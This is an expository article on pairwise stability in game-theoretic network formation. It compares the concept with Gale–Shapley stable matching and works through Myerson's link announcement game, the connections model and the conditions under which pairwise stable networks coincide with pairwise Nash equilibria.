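# Pairwise stability in network formation and its relation to stable matching

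## Players, links and the stable marriage problem

Pairwise stability is a condition in game theory for networks whose members choose their own connections. It applies where a connection needs the agreement of two parties and lasts only as long as both want it, as with friendships, trading partnerships and alliances. Jackson and Wolinsky introduced it in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (1996). In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013), Gale and Shapley had posed a narrower problem that also depends on mutual consent. They asked how to marry off a community of men and women so that no man and woman would both rather leave their spouses for each other. Economists call such an arrangement a stable matching. The marriage problem is narrower because each person has at most one partner and cares only about who that partner is, whereas a person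 in a network may have many partners and may also care about connections between other people.

### Networks, payoffs and consent

A network is a set of players together with the links between them. The players may be people, firms or countries. Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, numbers them from 1 to n and writes ij for the link between players i and j. A link runs both ways, so 12 and 21 are the same link, and it is either present or absent, never strong or weak. (Citations between authors do not fit this description, because one author can cite another who never cites back.)

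A network g is a list of links. With three players, g = {12, 23} is the network in which player 2 is linked to players 1 and 3, who are not linked to each other. A player's degree is the number of links the player has, so player 2 has degree 2 and the others have degree 1. Three players have three possible links and therefore eight possible networks, counting the empty one, while four players have 64 possible networks.

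Jackson writes g + ij for the network g with the link ij added, and g − ij for g with the link ij deleted. If g = {12, 23}, then g + 13 is the complete network {12, 13, 23} and g − 23 is {12}.

Each player assigns a number, the payoff, to every possible network. Write uᵢ(g) for the payoff of player i in network g. The payoff attaches to the whole network and not to the player's own links, because links elsewhere can matter too. Jackson gives an example, from joint work with Alison Watts, in which four players trade goods along their links. A link is costly to the two players who maintain it, but it can also improve the flow of goods to everyone connected to them. Four of the 64 networks have these payoffs:

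| Network | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {12, 34} | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| {12, 23, 34} | 13 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| {12, 23} | 11 | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| {12} | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 has the same single link in every row, yet gets anything from 7 to 13 depending on what the others do.

Under Jackson and Wolinsky's rule for changing a network, a link forms only if both players consent to it. Either player can break the link alone, which is called severance.

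The four-trader example illustrates the rule. Starting from {12, 34}, players 2 and 3 link because each gains, going from 7 to 8. Player 3 then cuts the link to player 4 and rises to 11, while player 4, whose consent is not needed, drops from 13 to 0. Player 2, now down to 6, cuts the link to player 3 and returns to 7. Players 3 and 4 then have no links and no payoff, so they link, which restores {12, 34}. Every step benefits the players who take it, and the cycle can repeat forever.

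### The marriage problem

Gale and Shapley wanted a way to assign applicants to colleges that both sides would have reason to accept. They began with the special case in which each college has one place, and they described it as a marriage problem.

The stable marriage problem has n men and n women, each of whom ranks the members of the opposite sex without ties. A matching pairs men with women so that nobody has more than one partner. In the simplest version, everybody prefers any partner to being single. More generally, people may rank only their acceptable partners, meaning those they prefer to being single. Gale and Shapley allowed for this in the college version, where applicants omit colleges they would never attend and colleges turn away applicants they would never admit.

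A blocking pair is a man and a woman who are not married to each other but would both gain by leaving any current partners and marrying. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and nobody prefers being single to their current partner. The condition comes from Gale and Shapley, though they did not use the term "blocking pair".

A matching is a very restricted kind of network. In *The Evolution of Roommate Networks*, Klaus, Klijn and Walzl (2007) describe the closely related problem of pairing room-mates in terms of networks where each player has at most one link and a payoff that depends only on who is at the other end of it. Marriage adds the restriction that links run only between a man and a woman.

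Take three men and three women with these preferences, best first:

| Men | Ranking | Women | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Rosa, Sara, Tina | Rosa | Ben, Carl, Adam |
| Ben | Sara, Rosa, Tina | Sara | Carl, Adam, Ben |
| Carl | Rosa, Sara, Tina | Tina | Adam, Ben, Carl |

The matching of Adam with Rosa, Ben with Sara, and Carl with Tina is unstable, even though it gives as many men as possible their first choice. Carl prefers Rosa to Tina, and Rosa prefers Carl to Adam, so Carl and Rosa are a blocking pair, and so are Carl and Sara.

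### Deferred acceptance

Gale and Shapley's procedure, deferred acceptance, always finds a stable matching. In the first stage, every man proposes to the woman at the top of his list. A woman with several proposals rejects all but the man she likes best, whom she holds without yet accepting in case someone better proposes later. In each later stage, every man who was just rejected proposes to the next woman on his list, and each woman keeps the best of her new proposers and the man she is holding, and rejects the rest. When a stage passes without a rejection, each woman marries the man she holds.

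| Stage | Proposals | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adam and Carl to Rosa, Ben to Sara | Rosa holds Carl and rejects Adam; Sara holds Ben |
| 2 | Adam to Sara | Sara holds Adam and rejects Ben |
| 3 | Ben to Rosa | Rosa holds Ben and rejects Carl |
| 4 | Carl to Sara | Sara holds Carl and rejects Adam |
| 5 | Adam to Tina | Tina holds Adam |

The outcome pairs Ben with Rosa, Carl with Sara and Adam with Tina. Adam has his last choice and would leave Tina for either of the other two women, but neither would accept him. All three women have their first choice, even though the men did the proposing.

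With three couples, the procedure takes at most five stages. It stops once every woman has had a proposal, so the men can make at most seven proposals, three to each of two women and one to the third. They make three in the first stage and at least one in each later stage. The same count for n couples gives Gale and Shapley's bound of n² − 2n + 2 stages. For four couples the bound is ten, and Gale and Shapley give an example that reaches it.

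The bound also shows that the procedure ends. When it does, there is no blocking pair. Suppose John prefers Mary to his wife. He proposed to women in order of preference, so he proposed to Mary before he proposed to his wife. Mary must have rejected him for a man she liked better, and after that she replaced her partner only with someone she liked even more. She therefore prefers her husband to John, so John and Mary are not a blocking pair. The same argument applies to any man and woman.

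The argument doesn't require equal numbers of men and women. If there are more men than women, the procedure ends when every man is either on hold or has run out of women to ask. The argument also holds when people find some partners unacceptable. A man then proposes only to women he finds acceptable, and a woman rejects an unacceptable man at once. Some people may stay single, but the matching is still stable. If colleges take the place of women, a college with q places holds its best q applicants instead of one.

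A market can have several stable matchings. If two of the lists above are changed, so that Ben ranks Sara, Tina, Rosa and Carl ranks Tina, Rosa, Sara, the market becomes one of Gale and Shapley's own examples. Three of its six possible matchings are stable. One gives every man his first choice and every woman her last, another does the reverse, and the third gives everybody their second choice. The first results when the men propose, and the second when the women do.

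In general, every proposer does at least as well under deferred acceptance as in any other stable matching. To see why, call a woman possible for a man if at least one stable matching pairs them, and suppose that some man is rejected by a woman who is possible for him. In the first such rejection, say Mary rejects John in favour of Peter, although some stable matching pairs John with Mary. No woman possible for Peter has rejected him so far, so he prefers Mary to any other woman who is possible for him, including his partner in that stable matching. Mary prefers Peter to John. Peter and Mary would therefore block the matching, which contradicts its stability. So no woman who is possible for a man ever rejects him, and each man ends up with the best of the women who are possible for him.

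### Nash equilibrium

Graduates of American medical schools find their first hospital posts through a clearinghouse that collects their ranked lists. According to *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004), an important factor in the success of such clearinghouses is whether it is a Nash equilibrium for applicants and employers to take part in a way that produces a stable matching.

A Nash equilibrium, which Nash (1950) defined in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Holt and Roth's test is whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their choices at the same time.

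Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can move from 3 to 4 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0. Both would gain if they switched together, but the definition of equilibrium covers only changes that one player makes alone, and forming a link requires both players to agree.

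### Two meanings of "pairwise stable"

Jackson and Wolinsky's condition does cover changes by two players, though only small ones. A network g is pairwise stable if it meets two requirements:

- For every link ij in g, neither end gains by cutting it: uᵢ(g) ≥ uᵢ(g − ij) and uⱼ(g) ≥ uⱼ(g − ij).
- For every link ij missing from g, if one end would gain from it, the other would lose: if uᵢ(g + ij) > uᵢ(g), then uⱼ(g + ij) < uⱼ(g).

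Each requirement compares g with a network that differs from it by one link. None of the four networks in the trading example meets both requirements, and Jackson presents the example as one in which no pairwise stable network exists. By contrast, Gale and Shapley proved that every marriage market has a stable matching.

In the matching literature, "pairwise stability" names a stronger condition than it does in network formation. Guiñazú, Juarez and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Substitutability*, study doctors and hospitals who may each sign several contracts. A new contract blocks an arrangement if both signatories would choose it from a pool of their existing contracts and the new one. Because they choose afresh from the whole pool, they can drop old contracts as they sign. Greinecker and Vocke (2026), in *Many-to-many stable matching in large economies*, also let a pair drop existing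 contracts in the same move. They point out that there is no single agreed way to extend the idea of a blocking pair to markets where people on both sides have several partners, so the exact definition needs checking even within the matching literature.

An arrangement can be pairwise stable in Jackson and Wolinsky's sense but not in the matching theorist's. In the unstable first attempt, the couples were Adam and Rosa, Ben and Sara, and Carl and Tina. Suppose that everybody would rather have one spouse than none or two. Carl and Rosa want to leave their spouses and marry each other, so a matching theorist would say that the arrangement is not pairwise stable. But nobody gains by just cutting a link or just adding a second spouse, so in Jackson and Wolinsky's sense it is pairwise stable. In discussing their definition, they note that it leaves out cutting old links and forming a new one at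 the same time, and that the usual notion of stability for the marriage problem considers moves of this kind.

Names vary within the network literature as well. The survey *Building social networks under consent* (2019) calls a pairwise stable network "strongly pairwise stable" if it also withstands players cutting any number of their links at once. In *Equilibria, Efficiency, and Inequality in Network Formation for Hiring and Opportunity* (2024), Dwork, Hays and colleagues use "pairwise Nash equilibrium" for the condition Jackson and Wolinsky analysed, and "defection-free pairwise Nash equilibrium" for one that lets a pair drop old partners as they link. Below, "pairwise stable" has Jackson and Wolinsky's meaning, and "stable" describes a matching with no blocking pair and no unwanted partner.

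## The link announcement game and why Nash equilibrium is not enough

Nash equilibrium is a condition on players' choices, so applying it to networks requires specifying what each player chooses and which network results. The economist Roger Myerson did this in 1991 with a simple game. Each player, independently and at the same time, lists the players they want to link to. A link forms whenever two players list each other, and everyone receives their payoff from the resulting network.

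The variable sᵢⱼ is 1 if player i names player j and 0 if not, and the link ij forms when sᵢⱼ × sⱼᵢ = 1. With three players, each has four possible lists (nobody, either one of the others, or both). The 64 combinations of lists produce only eight networks. The empty network results from 27 of the 64, because each of the three pairs can fail to link in three ways.

*Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibria in network formation* (Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç, 2009) calls the game simple and intuitive, but points out that mutual consent creates a coordination problem, even with only two players.

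### Mutual silence

Suppose that a link between two players is worth 1 to each of them, and that they get nothing without it. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff:

| | Player 2 names player 1 | Player 2 names nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 names player 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 names nobody | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both players name each other, either would lose by no longer naming the other, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If only player 1 names the other, player 2 gains by naming player 1 back, so this is not an equilibrium. If neither names the other, a player who starts to do so alone still gets 0 because the other player's list is still empty, so this is also a Nash equilibrium.

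Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players want exactly the same thing, and they can still get stuck without it.

The same holds for any number of players and any payoffs, even if every link would greatly benefit both players it connects. Suppose nobody names anybody, and player i switches to another list. A link between i and j requires j to name i, but j has named nobody, so the network stays empty and i's payoff doesn't change. Since no player can gain by switching, everyone naming nobody is a Nash equilibrium. *Building social networks under consent* calls this result Myerson's Lemma.

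A similar argument works for any other network. Suppose all players name exactly their partners in it. A player who changes their list can lose partners but cannot gain any, because only their current partners have named them. The lists are therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player gains by cutting some of their own links. If every link is worth 1 to each of the two players it joins, whatever the rest of the network looks like, nobody wants to cut one, and all 64 networks among four players are equilibrium outcomes. Their total payoffs range from 0 in the empty network to 12 in the complete one.

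The lemma shows only that Nash equilibrium cannot rule out the empty network. The survey presents it as a sign that purely selfish players do not form networks, which seems too strong. In the two-player game, naming each other is also an equilibrium, and selfish players prefer it to the empty network.

The standard ways to discard implausible equilibria work in the two-player game. Silence is weakly dominated, because naming the other player is never worse and sometimes better. Silence also fails trembling-hand perfection, which requires a choice to remain good when the other players may make rare mistakes. If player 2 might name player 1 by accident, player 1 should name player 2.

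Jackson argues that neither idea is enough in general, and a small change to the example supports this. Suppose that naming someone lowers a player's payoff by 0.1, whether or not the other player reciprocates. A player who names the other without being named back now gets −0.1 instead of 0. Silence is therefore no longer dominated, and rare mistakes by the other player do not make naming worthwhile, even though both players would get 0.9 if they named each other.

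Ruling out dominated strategies can also fail to exclude the empty network when naming is free. Suppose that, among three players, a player with one link gets 1 if the partner has no other link and −1 if the partner has one, while a player with no links gets 0. If players 2 and 3 have named each other and player 2 has also named player 1, then player 1 gets −1 by naming only player 2 and 0 by staying silent. Silence is sometimes the better choice, so it is not dominated. Yet when all three are silent, any two would gain by linking.

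### Who must agree to a change

A link between players i and j exists only when each lists the other, so that sᵢⱼ × sⱼᵢ = 1. If neither lists the other, both must change their lists to create the link, but once it exists, either can end it alone. Nash equilibrium considers changes by only one player at a time, so it accounts for players cutting links but misses links that two players would both like to form when neither has listed the other.

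Pairwise stability solves this problem by letting two players add a link together and either player end it alone. Dwork and colleagues give the same reason for using a condition that allows joint moves. Under such a rule, the outcome in the two-player game where neither player announces the link is unstable, because the two can move together from 0 to 1.

It matters both that adding a link requires two players' consent and that either player can end it alone. Suppose a link is worth 1 to player 1 and −2 to player 2. If player 1 could add it alone, the empty network would count as unstable, although player 2 would never agree to the link. If ending the link took both players, the linked network would count as stable, although player 2 wants to leave.

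Another approach is to have players decide in sequence instead of all at once. Jackson describes a game of this kind that Robert Aumann and Myerson proposed in 1988. Pairs decide in a fixed order whether to link. Each pair knows what earlier pairs have done and anticipates what later pairs will do. Links are permanent, but a pair that declined may reconsider if a later pair forms a link. This second chance lets players make credible threats, such as player 1 telling player 2, "I will link to player 3 only if you do."

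With two players, the sequential game removes the problem because the pair decides to link. But Jackson notes that in larger groups the game is hard to analyse, and the order of the pairs can affect which network forms. The prediction is then arbitrary if a modeller has no reason to prefer one order over another.

Another repair relies on players' beliefs about each other. Robert Gilles's survey reports models in which players trust others when they decide whom to name, and networks with links then emerge without any joint moves. In the version Gilles developed with Sudipta Sarangi, the resulting networks are all pairwise stable. Gilles acknowledges the drawback that this kind of trust is a leap of faith rather than a calculation.

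### Where the consent rule fits

Many relationships follow the rule closely. Two people are friends only if both want to be, and either can end the friendship. A trading partnership needs both a willing buyer and seller, and it ends when either one leaves. Two researchers must both agree to write a paper together, and either can stop working on it.

Some links need no consent. For example, anyone can link to someone else's web page or cite another author's work. Bala and Goyal (2000), in *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, study networks in which the person who initiates a link bears its whole cost. *Nash Networks with Heterogeneous Agents* builds on their work and states that anyone who makes the necessary investment can link to others without their consent.

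Nash equilibrium works much better when either player can create a link alone. Suppose again that a link is worth 1 to each of two players, but that either can create it at a cost of 0.4. Having no link is no longer an equilibrium, because a player who creates it goes from 0 to 0.6. In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, one player creates the link and gets 0.6, while the other gets 1. Each player would prefer the other to create the link, but it forms in both equilibria.

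If the cost is 1.5, the empty network is an equilibrium because neither player alone finds the link worth paying for, although it is worth 2 to the two of them together.

With more players, Nash equilibrium can be quite selective. In one of Bala and Goyal's models, information flows only towards the person who made the link. If players want to reach as many others as possible with as few links as possible, the only networks in which everyone's choice is strictly best are the empty network and the wheel, in which each player makes one link and receives one. The earlier *Self-Organization in Communication Networks* (Bala and Goyal, 1996) shows that when people revise such links from time to time, the process always settles down. But the four traders in Jackson's example, whose links need mutual consent, can cycle through the same networks forever.

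Gilles calls the one-sided approach unsatisfactory, arguing that it presumes consent and has little application to social and economic life. This criticism is fair for friendships and business partnerships, but weaker for citations and web links, which don't require consent.

Other links are harder to end than the rule assumes. Caulier, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2008), in *Contractually stable networks*, consider players who belong to groups with binding agreements, such as firms that share a research laboratory. A firm in the laboratory may need its partners' permission to sign or end an agreement with an outsider. They also use an example from Jacques Drèze and Joseph Greenberg of a workers' cooperative whose members cannot leave without permission.

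Caulier and colleagues compare a rule that requires all group members to gain from a change with one that requires more than half to gain. In a partnership of two, the rules are equivalent because one partner is only half the group. Under either rule, neither partner can leave unless both gain.

Such a contract would stop the cycle among the four traders. The cycle depends on player 3 cutting the link to player 4, which leaves player 4 with nothing. If ending the link required both players' consent, player 4 would refuse. The assumption that either player can cut a link alone therefore fits only some relationships, and it can determine whether a stable network exists.

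### Larger groups

The most demanding condition, which Aumann defined in 1959, allows for joint changes by groups of any size, not just pairs. A set of choices is a strong equilibrium if no group can change its members' choices together so that every member gains. In Myerson's game, a group can add links between its members and cut any link that involves a member.

Luo, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2020), in *Coalition-proof stable networks*, give a three-player example where this makes a difference. Without links, everyone gets 0. With one link, the linked players get 3 each and the third gets 2. With two links, the player in the middle gets 5 and the others get 1 each. In the complete network, everyone gets 4.

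No single player or pair of players can profitably deviate from a network with one link. A linked player who cuts the link falls from 3 to 0. Either linked player would rise from 3 to 5 by adding a link to the third player, but the third would fall from 2 to 1 and so refuses. All three players, however, can move to the complete network, where each is better off. Only the complete network is a strong equilibrium outcome.

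*Strongly stable networks*, by Jackson and van den Nouweland, shows why the condition is attractive when each connected group of players shares its value equally. If any networks can then withstand deviations by every possible group of players, they are the ones with the highest total value.

Often, however, no network can. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a model by Paul Belleflamme and Francis Bloch in which firms agree to stay out of each other's home markets. Each firm has one home market and sells in every other market unless it has an agreement with the firm based there. If k firms sell in a market, each earns 100/(k + 1)² from it. With three firms, the profits are:

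| Agreements | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| {23} | 28.47 | 17.36 | 17.36 |
| {12, 23} | 22.22 | 25 | 22.22 |
| {12, 13, 23} | 25 | 25 | 25 |

No network is a strong equilibrium outcome. If there are no agreements, all three firms gain by signing all three. If all three are signed, firm 1 can cancel both of its agreements and earn 28.47 instead of 25. Firms 2 and 3 are then left with 17.36 each, and either would do better to cancel the last agreement. In the network {12, 23}, firm 1 gains by cancelling its one agreement.

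The firms' joint move to three agreements looks doubtful, because any firm would break the deal as soon as it was signed. In 1987 Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed coalition-proof equilibrium, a condition that discounts such deals. A group's deal counts against a set of choices only if no smaller group within it would then break the deal through a plan that meets the same standard.

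Luo and colleagues found a flaw in applying this condition to Myerson's game. In one of their examples, players 1, 3 and 4 are all linked to each other and get a payoff of 0 each, while player 2 has no links. If players 1 and 3 drop player 4 from their lists, they get 2 each and player 4 gets −2. Player 4's list still names player 3, so player 3 can then drop player 1, name player 4 again, and get 4. Player 4 falls to −3 and would refuse the link if asked, but the old list still counts as consent. The agreement between players 1 and 3 therefore looks unreliable, though only because player 3 can restore a link that player 4 no longer wants.

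Their own condition, coalition-proof stability, closes this gap by applying the idea to links instead of lists. Anyone who gets a new link must belong to the group that makes the change, and must gain from it. In the market-sharing model, the empty network is then the only stable one. For the four traders, {12, 34} is stable. Players 2 and 3 would both gain by linking, but player 3 would then drop player 4 and leave player 2 worse off than at the start, so the deal isn't credible. For some other payoffs, however, no network is coalition-proof stable.

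Pairs are a natural minimum because a link that requires consent needs the agreement of the two people it connects and nobody else. Larger groups need more information and more coordination. Among 20 people there are 190 pairs, but 1,048,555 groups of two or more. Jackson thinks it reasonable to consider groups of any size when a few firms in an industry negotiate agreements, but less reasonable for friendships in a large society.

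Ties aside, a network that fails the test for pairs also fails the test that allows groups of any size to deviate, so checking pairs first rules out only networks that the larger test would also reject. The same is not true of coalition-proof stability. The network {12, 34} fails the test for pairs, but whether that is a reason to reject it depends on whether player 2 can anticipate the next move.

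### An objection: one person is enough to cause trouble

In *Unilateral stability in matching problems*, Richter and Rubinstein (2024) question whether instability requires a joint move. They argue that when everyone is in a couple, one person can cause instability by approaching somebody else's partner. Even a failed approach can do this, because the person's own partner feels resentful and bad feeling spreads. The person also need not know that the other is interested, since they may just be trying their luck or hoping that flattery will change the other's mind.

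A stable matching can look very unsettled by this standard. Suppose a market has two women, who both prefer David to Eric, and two men, who both prefer Uma to Vera. The only stable matching pairs David with Uma and Eric with Vera. Eric would still like to approach Uma, and Vera would like to approach David. Neither wish makes the matching unstable under the usual definition, because Uma and David would refuse, but Richter and Rubinstein count both as threats to harmony.

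If people may approach anyone they like, harmony requires everyone to have their first choice, which is rarely possible. Richter and Rubinstein therefore look for social norms that limit who may approach whom. The simplest is a set of taboos on particular couples. They look for a set of permitted couples that lets everyone be matched with their favourite permitted partner, and require that no larger set would support harmony under any matching.

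Oddly, the stable matching in the small market needs two taboos, on Eric with Uma and on Vera with David, while the other matching, David with Vera and Eric with Uma, needs only a taboo on David with Uma. Both matchings are equilibria. Richter and Rubinstein prove that, in general, a matching is an equilibrium of this kind exactly when it is Pareto-optimal, meaning nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

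Other norms depend on status. If people may approach only those whose status is no higher than their own, any equilibrium is also a stable matching. In the small market, David and Uma have high status and Eric and Vera have low status, so Eric may not approach Uma. If instead people may not approach anyone of higher status than their current partner, pairing David with Vera and Eric with Uma can also be an equilibrium. This happens, for example, when David has the highest status, followed by Eric, Uma and Vera. David may not approach Uma because she ranks above his partner, Vera, and Uma may not approach David because he ranks above her partner, Eric.

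Power can play the same role. If people can approach only those weaker than themselves, every equilibrium is again a stable matching, because if two people preferred each other to their partners, the stronger could approach the weaker. If a person must also be stronger than the other's partner, an equilibrium always exists, but it need not be a stable matching. We can find one by letting the most powerful person choose a partner, removing the couple, and repeating this with the people who remain. If Eric is the most powerful, he chooses Uma, and David is left with Vera even though he and Uma prefer each other to their partners.

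Richter and Rubinstein accept that it is often natural to test for joint moves. They offer their conditions as a complement to the usual one, rather than a replacement, for situations where making an approach is itself harmful. This limited claim seems right, since people in a workplace or a small village may well care more about who makes advances than about who ends up with whom.

The case for joint moves is stronger when the aim is to predict which links will form. Payoffs here depend only on the network, and a rejected approach leaves the network unchanged, so it doesn't change anyone's payoff. A modeller who thinks rejected approaches do harm can include that harm in the payoffs, as the charge of 0.1 for naming someone did in the two-player game.

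The norms can also support many different matchings. If ten men all rank ten women the same way, and the women all rank the men the same way, there is exactly one stable matching. But each of the 3,628,800 ways of pairing them is an equilibrium under some set of taboos, and Richter and Rubinstein deliberately do not say which norms are likely to arise. Nash equilibrium has a similar weakness in Myerson's game, where almost any network can be an equilibrium.

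Some of these norms also have to keep two people apart who want to be together. When David is with Vera and Uma is with Eric, David and Uma both want to break the taboo and can do so without anyone's help. The matching is unlikely to last unless somebody enforces the norm.

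## The connections model: pairwise stability and pairwise Nash equilibrium

A definition of stability against moves by pairs must specify what an indifferent player does and how many links a player may cut at once. Jackson and Wolinsky let a player cut only one link at a time, and they count indifference to a new link as consent.

A network is pairwise stable in Jackson and Wolinsky's sense if no player would gain by cutting one of their links and no two unlinked players could add a link that helps one without hurting the other. If one player would gain from a missing link and the other is indifferent, the link forms, so the network without it is unstable. If neither player would gain, the link need not form.

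Jackson and Wolinsky chose this condition partly because it is weak. Any property shared by all networks that satisfy it is also shared by all networks that satisfy a stronger condition.

### Friends of friends

Their connections model describes people who benefit from those they know and, to a lesser extent, from friends of friends. Let tᵢⱼ be the number of links on the shortest path between players i and j. Player i receives δ raised to the power tᵢⱼ from each player j, where the decay δ lies between 0 and 1, and nothing from players whom no path reaches. Each end of a link also pays a cost c for it. The payoff is therefore

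uᵢ(g) = (sum of δ^tᵢⱼ over all other players j) − c × (degree of i).

With a decay of 0.5, a direct partner is worth 0.5, a partner's partner 0.25, and someone three links away 0.125.

Take four players and a link cost of 0.3, and let player 1 be the centre of a star, linked to each of the others, who have no other links. The centre earns 3 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.6. Each of the others earns 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 − 0.3 = 0.7. The star has three links to cut and three to add, but by symmetry only two changes need checking:

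| Change | Player | Payoff before | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 12 | 1 (centre) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cut 12 | 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Add 23 | 2 and 3 (each) | 0.7 | 0.65 |

Nobody gains from either change, so the star is pairwise stable. The circle {12, 23, 34, 14}, where each player earns 0.65, is also pairwise stable. A player who cut a link would earn 0.575, and two opposite players who added a link would each earn 0.6.

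The four stars and three circles are the only pairwise stable networks among the 64. If a network has separate parts, two players from different parts always gain by linking, because a direct partner brings 0.5 and costs 0.3. If a network contains a triangle, at least one of the triangle's links only turns a two-step connection into a direct one. That is worth 0.25, less than the link's cost, so either player would gain by cutting it. The only connected networks without triangles are stars, circles and lines, and the two players at the ends of a line would both gain by linking to form a circle, which raises each one's payoff from 0.575 to 0.65.

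If the cost rises to 0.6, the centre of the star earns 3 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.3. It gains 0.1 from each link it cuts, so it cuts all three, leaving the empty network. The other players, who earned 0.4 each in the star, now earn nothing, and the total payoff of the four players falls from 0.9 to 0.

No other network with links is stable at this cost either. A link to a player who has no other links brings a benefit of 0.5 and costs 0.6, so nobody keeps such a link, and every player with any links must have at least two. With four players, the only remaining networks are the triangle, the circle, the circle with one diagonal and the complete network. In each of them, some player gains by cutting a link.

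When the centre of the star cuts its link to player 2, it saves 0.1 and player 2 loses 0.4, so player 2 could pay the centre to keep the link and both would be better off than without it. Jackson and Wolinsky consider side payments of this kind. If a pair of players cuts or adds a link only when doing so raises their combined payoff, the star is stable at a link cost of 0.6.

The rule about indifference matters when the cost of a link is exactly 0.5. Suppose there are three players and only 2 and 3 are linked. If players 1 and 2 form a link, player 1's payoff rises from 0 to 0.25 because the link also connects player 1 to player 3 indirectly. Player 2's payoff doesn't change, because the link's benefit of 0.5 equals its cost. Under Jackson and Wolinsky's rule, the link forms. They also discuss a version in which both players must strictly gain, under which the network {23} would be stable.

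### Thresholds

For any number of players n, Jackson and Wolinsky compare the pairwise stable networks with the network that has the highest total payoff:

| Link cost | Pairwise stable | Highest total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below δ − δ² | Only the complete network | Complete network |
| Between δ − δ² and δ | The star, and sometimes others | Star |
| Above δ | The empty network, and sometimes others in which every linked player has at least two links | Star up to a cost of δ + (n − 2)δ²/2, then the empty network |

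With a decay of 0.5, the complete network is stable when the link cost is below 0.25, and the star is stable when it is between 0.25 and 0.5. For four players, the star has the highest total payoff at link costs between 0.25 and 0.75.

The lower threshold, δ − δ², is the least a new link can add to each player's benefit. Two unlinked players are at least two steps apart, so each gets at most δ² from the other, and a link raises this to δ. If the cost is below δ − δ², every unlinked pair therefore gains by linking. In a star, two outer players would each gain exactly δ − δ² from a link, so they don't form one if the cost is higher. The centre gets only δ from each link, because the outer players don't connect it to anyone else, so it keeps its links only while the cost is below δ.

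A pairwise stable network also never has two separate groups that both contain links. Suppose i and j are linked in one group, and k and l in the other. Since i keeps the link to j, it must be worth the cost to i. Then k would gain from linking to j, because k would also reach i through j. By the same argument, j would gain from linking to k, so the two would link and the network would not be pairwise stable.

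When a link costs more than δ, stable networks can have too many links. For example, if δ is 0.5 and a link costs 0.55, five players in a circle each earn 0.4. A player who cuts a link would earn 0.3875, and one who adds a link would earn 0.1, so the circle is pairwise stable, with a total payoff of 2. A star would use four links instead of five and have a total payoff of 2.6, but its centre would lose 0.05 on every link. In Jackson and Wolinsky's example, 16 players are arranged along the edges of a tetrahedron. When δ is 0.9 and a link costs 1, this 18-link network is stable and has a total payoff of about 140, compared with 167 for a star.

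### Cutting several links at once

A network can be pairwise stable even if a player would gain by cutting two links at once. For example, player 1 could earn 1 from having two links, 0 from one and 2 from none, while players 2 and 3 each earn 1 per link. Player 1 might run a workshop that needs both a supplier and a customer, but could earn more in a salaried job.

The complete network among these three players is pairwise stable. Player 1's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if it cut one link, the other two would lose by cutting any link, and there are no links left to add. But player 1 can raise its payoff to 2 by cutting both its links, which doesn't require anyone's consent.

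A pairwise Nash equilibrium is a pairwise stable network in which no player gains by cutting several links at once. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç define it as a pairwise stable network that is also a Nash equilibrium outcome of the link announcement game. The two definitions are equivalent because a player acting alone in that game can only lose partners. In the workshop example, the only pairwise Nash equilibrium is {23}. Players 2 and 3 would each like to link to player 1 as well, but player 1's payoff would fall from 2 to 0, so player 1 refuses.

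In *Stable Networks and Convex Payoffs*, Gilles and Sarangi (2005) give a similar example of a player they describe as stuck with bad company. The player earns 1 in the complete network, and would earn 0 after cutting either of their two links but 5 after cutting both.

### When the two conditions agree

In the connections model such traps cannot occur, and Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç proved a general theorem that explains why.

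For a set S of player i's links in network g, write Lᵢ(S) = uᵢ(g) − uᵢ(g − S) for what the player would lose by cutting all of them. A negative loss is a gain. Payoffs are α-submodular on a collection of networks, for some number α ≥ 0, if for every network in it, every player i and every set S of i's links,

Lᵢ(S) ≥ α × (sum of Lᵢ(ij) over the links ij in S).

With α = 1, this means that a player who cuts a group of links loses at least as much as the sum of the losses from cutting each one alone. This is typical of links that can substitute for one another, because a player who loses one can rely on the others, but a player who loses them all cannot. The workshop owner is in the opposite position. The owner loses 1 by cutting either link alone but gains 1 by cutting both, which is a loss of −1, and no α ≥ 0 makes −1 at least as large as 2α.

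By the theorem, the pairwise stable networks are the same as the pairwise Nash equilibria if and only if payoffs are α-submodular on the pairwise stable networks for some α ≥ 0.

Every pairwise Nash equilibrium is pairwise stable by definition, so we only need to check whether every pairwise stable network is also a pairwise Nash equilibrium. Assume the inequality holds and let g be pairwise stable. Nobody gains by cutting one link, so every Lᵢ(ij) is at least 0, and so is α times any sum of them. By the inequality, Lᵢ(S) is also at least 0, so nobody gains by cutting several links at once. Conversely, if the inequality fails for every α ≥ 0, it fails for α = 0. Then some player in some pairwise stable network has a set S with Lᵢ(S) < 0. That player gains by cutting S, so the network is not a pairwise Nash equilibrium.

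With α = 0, the condition says only that nobody in a pairwise stable network gains by cutting a group of links, so the equivalence in the theorem nearly restates the definition. The theorem is useful in practice because of the case α = 1, which a modeller can often verify from the form of the payoffs without first finding the stable networks. Where the theorem applies, a player with ten links needs to check only the ten links one at a time, rather than all 1,023 sets of links the player could cut.

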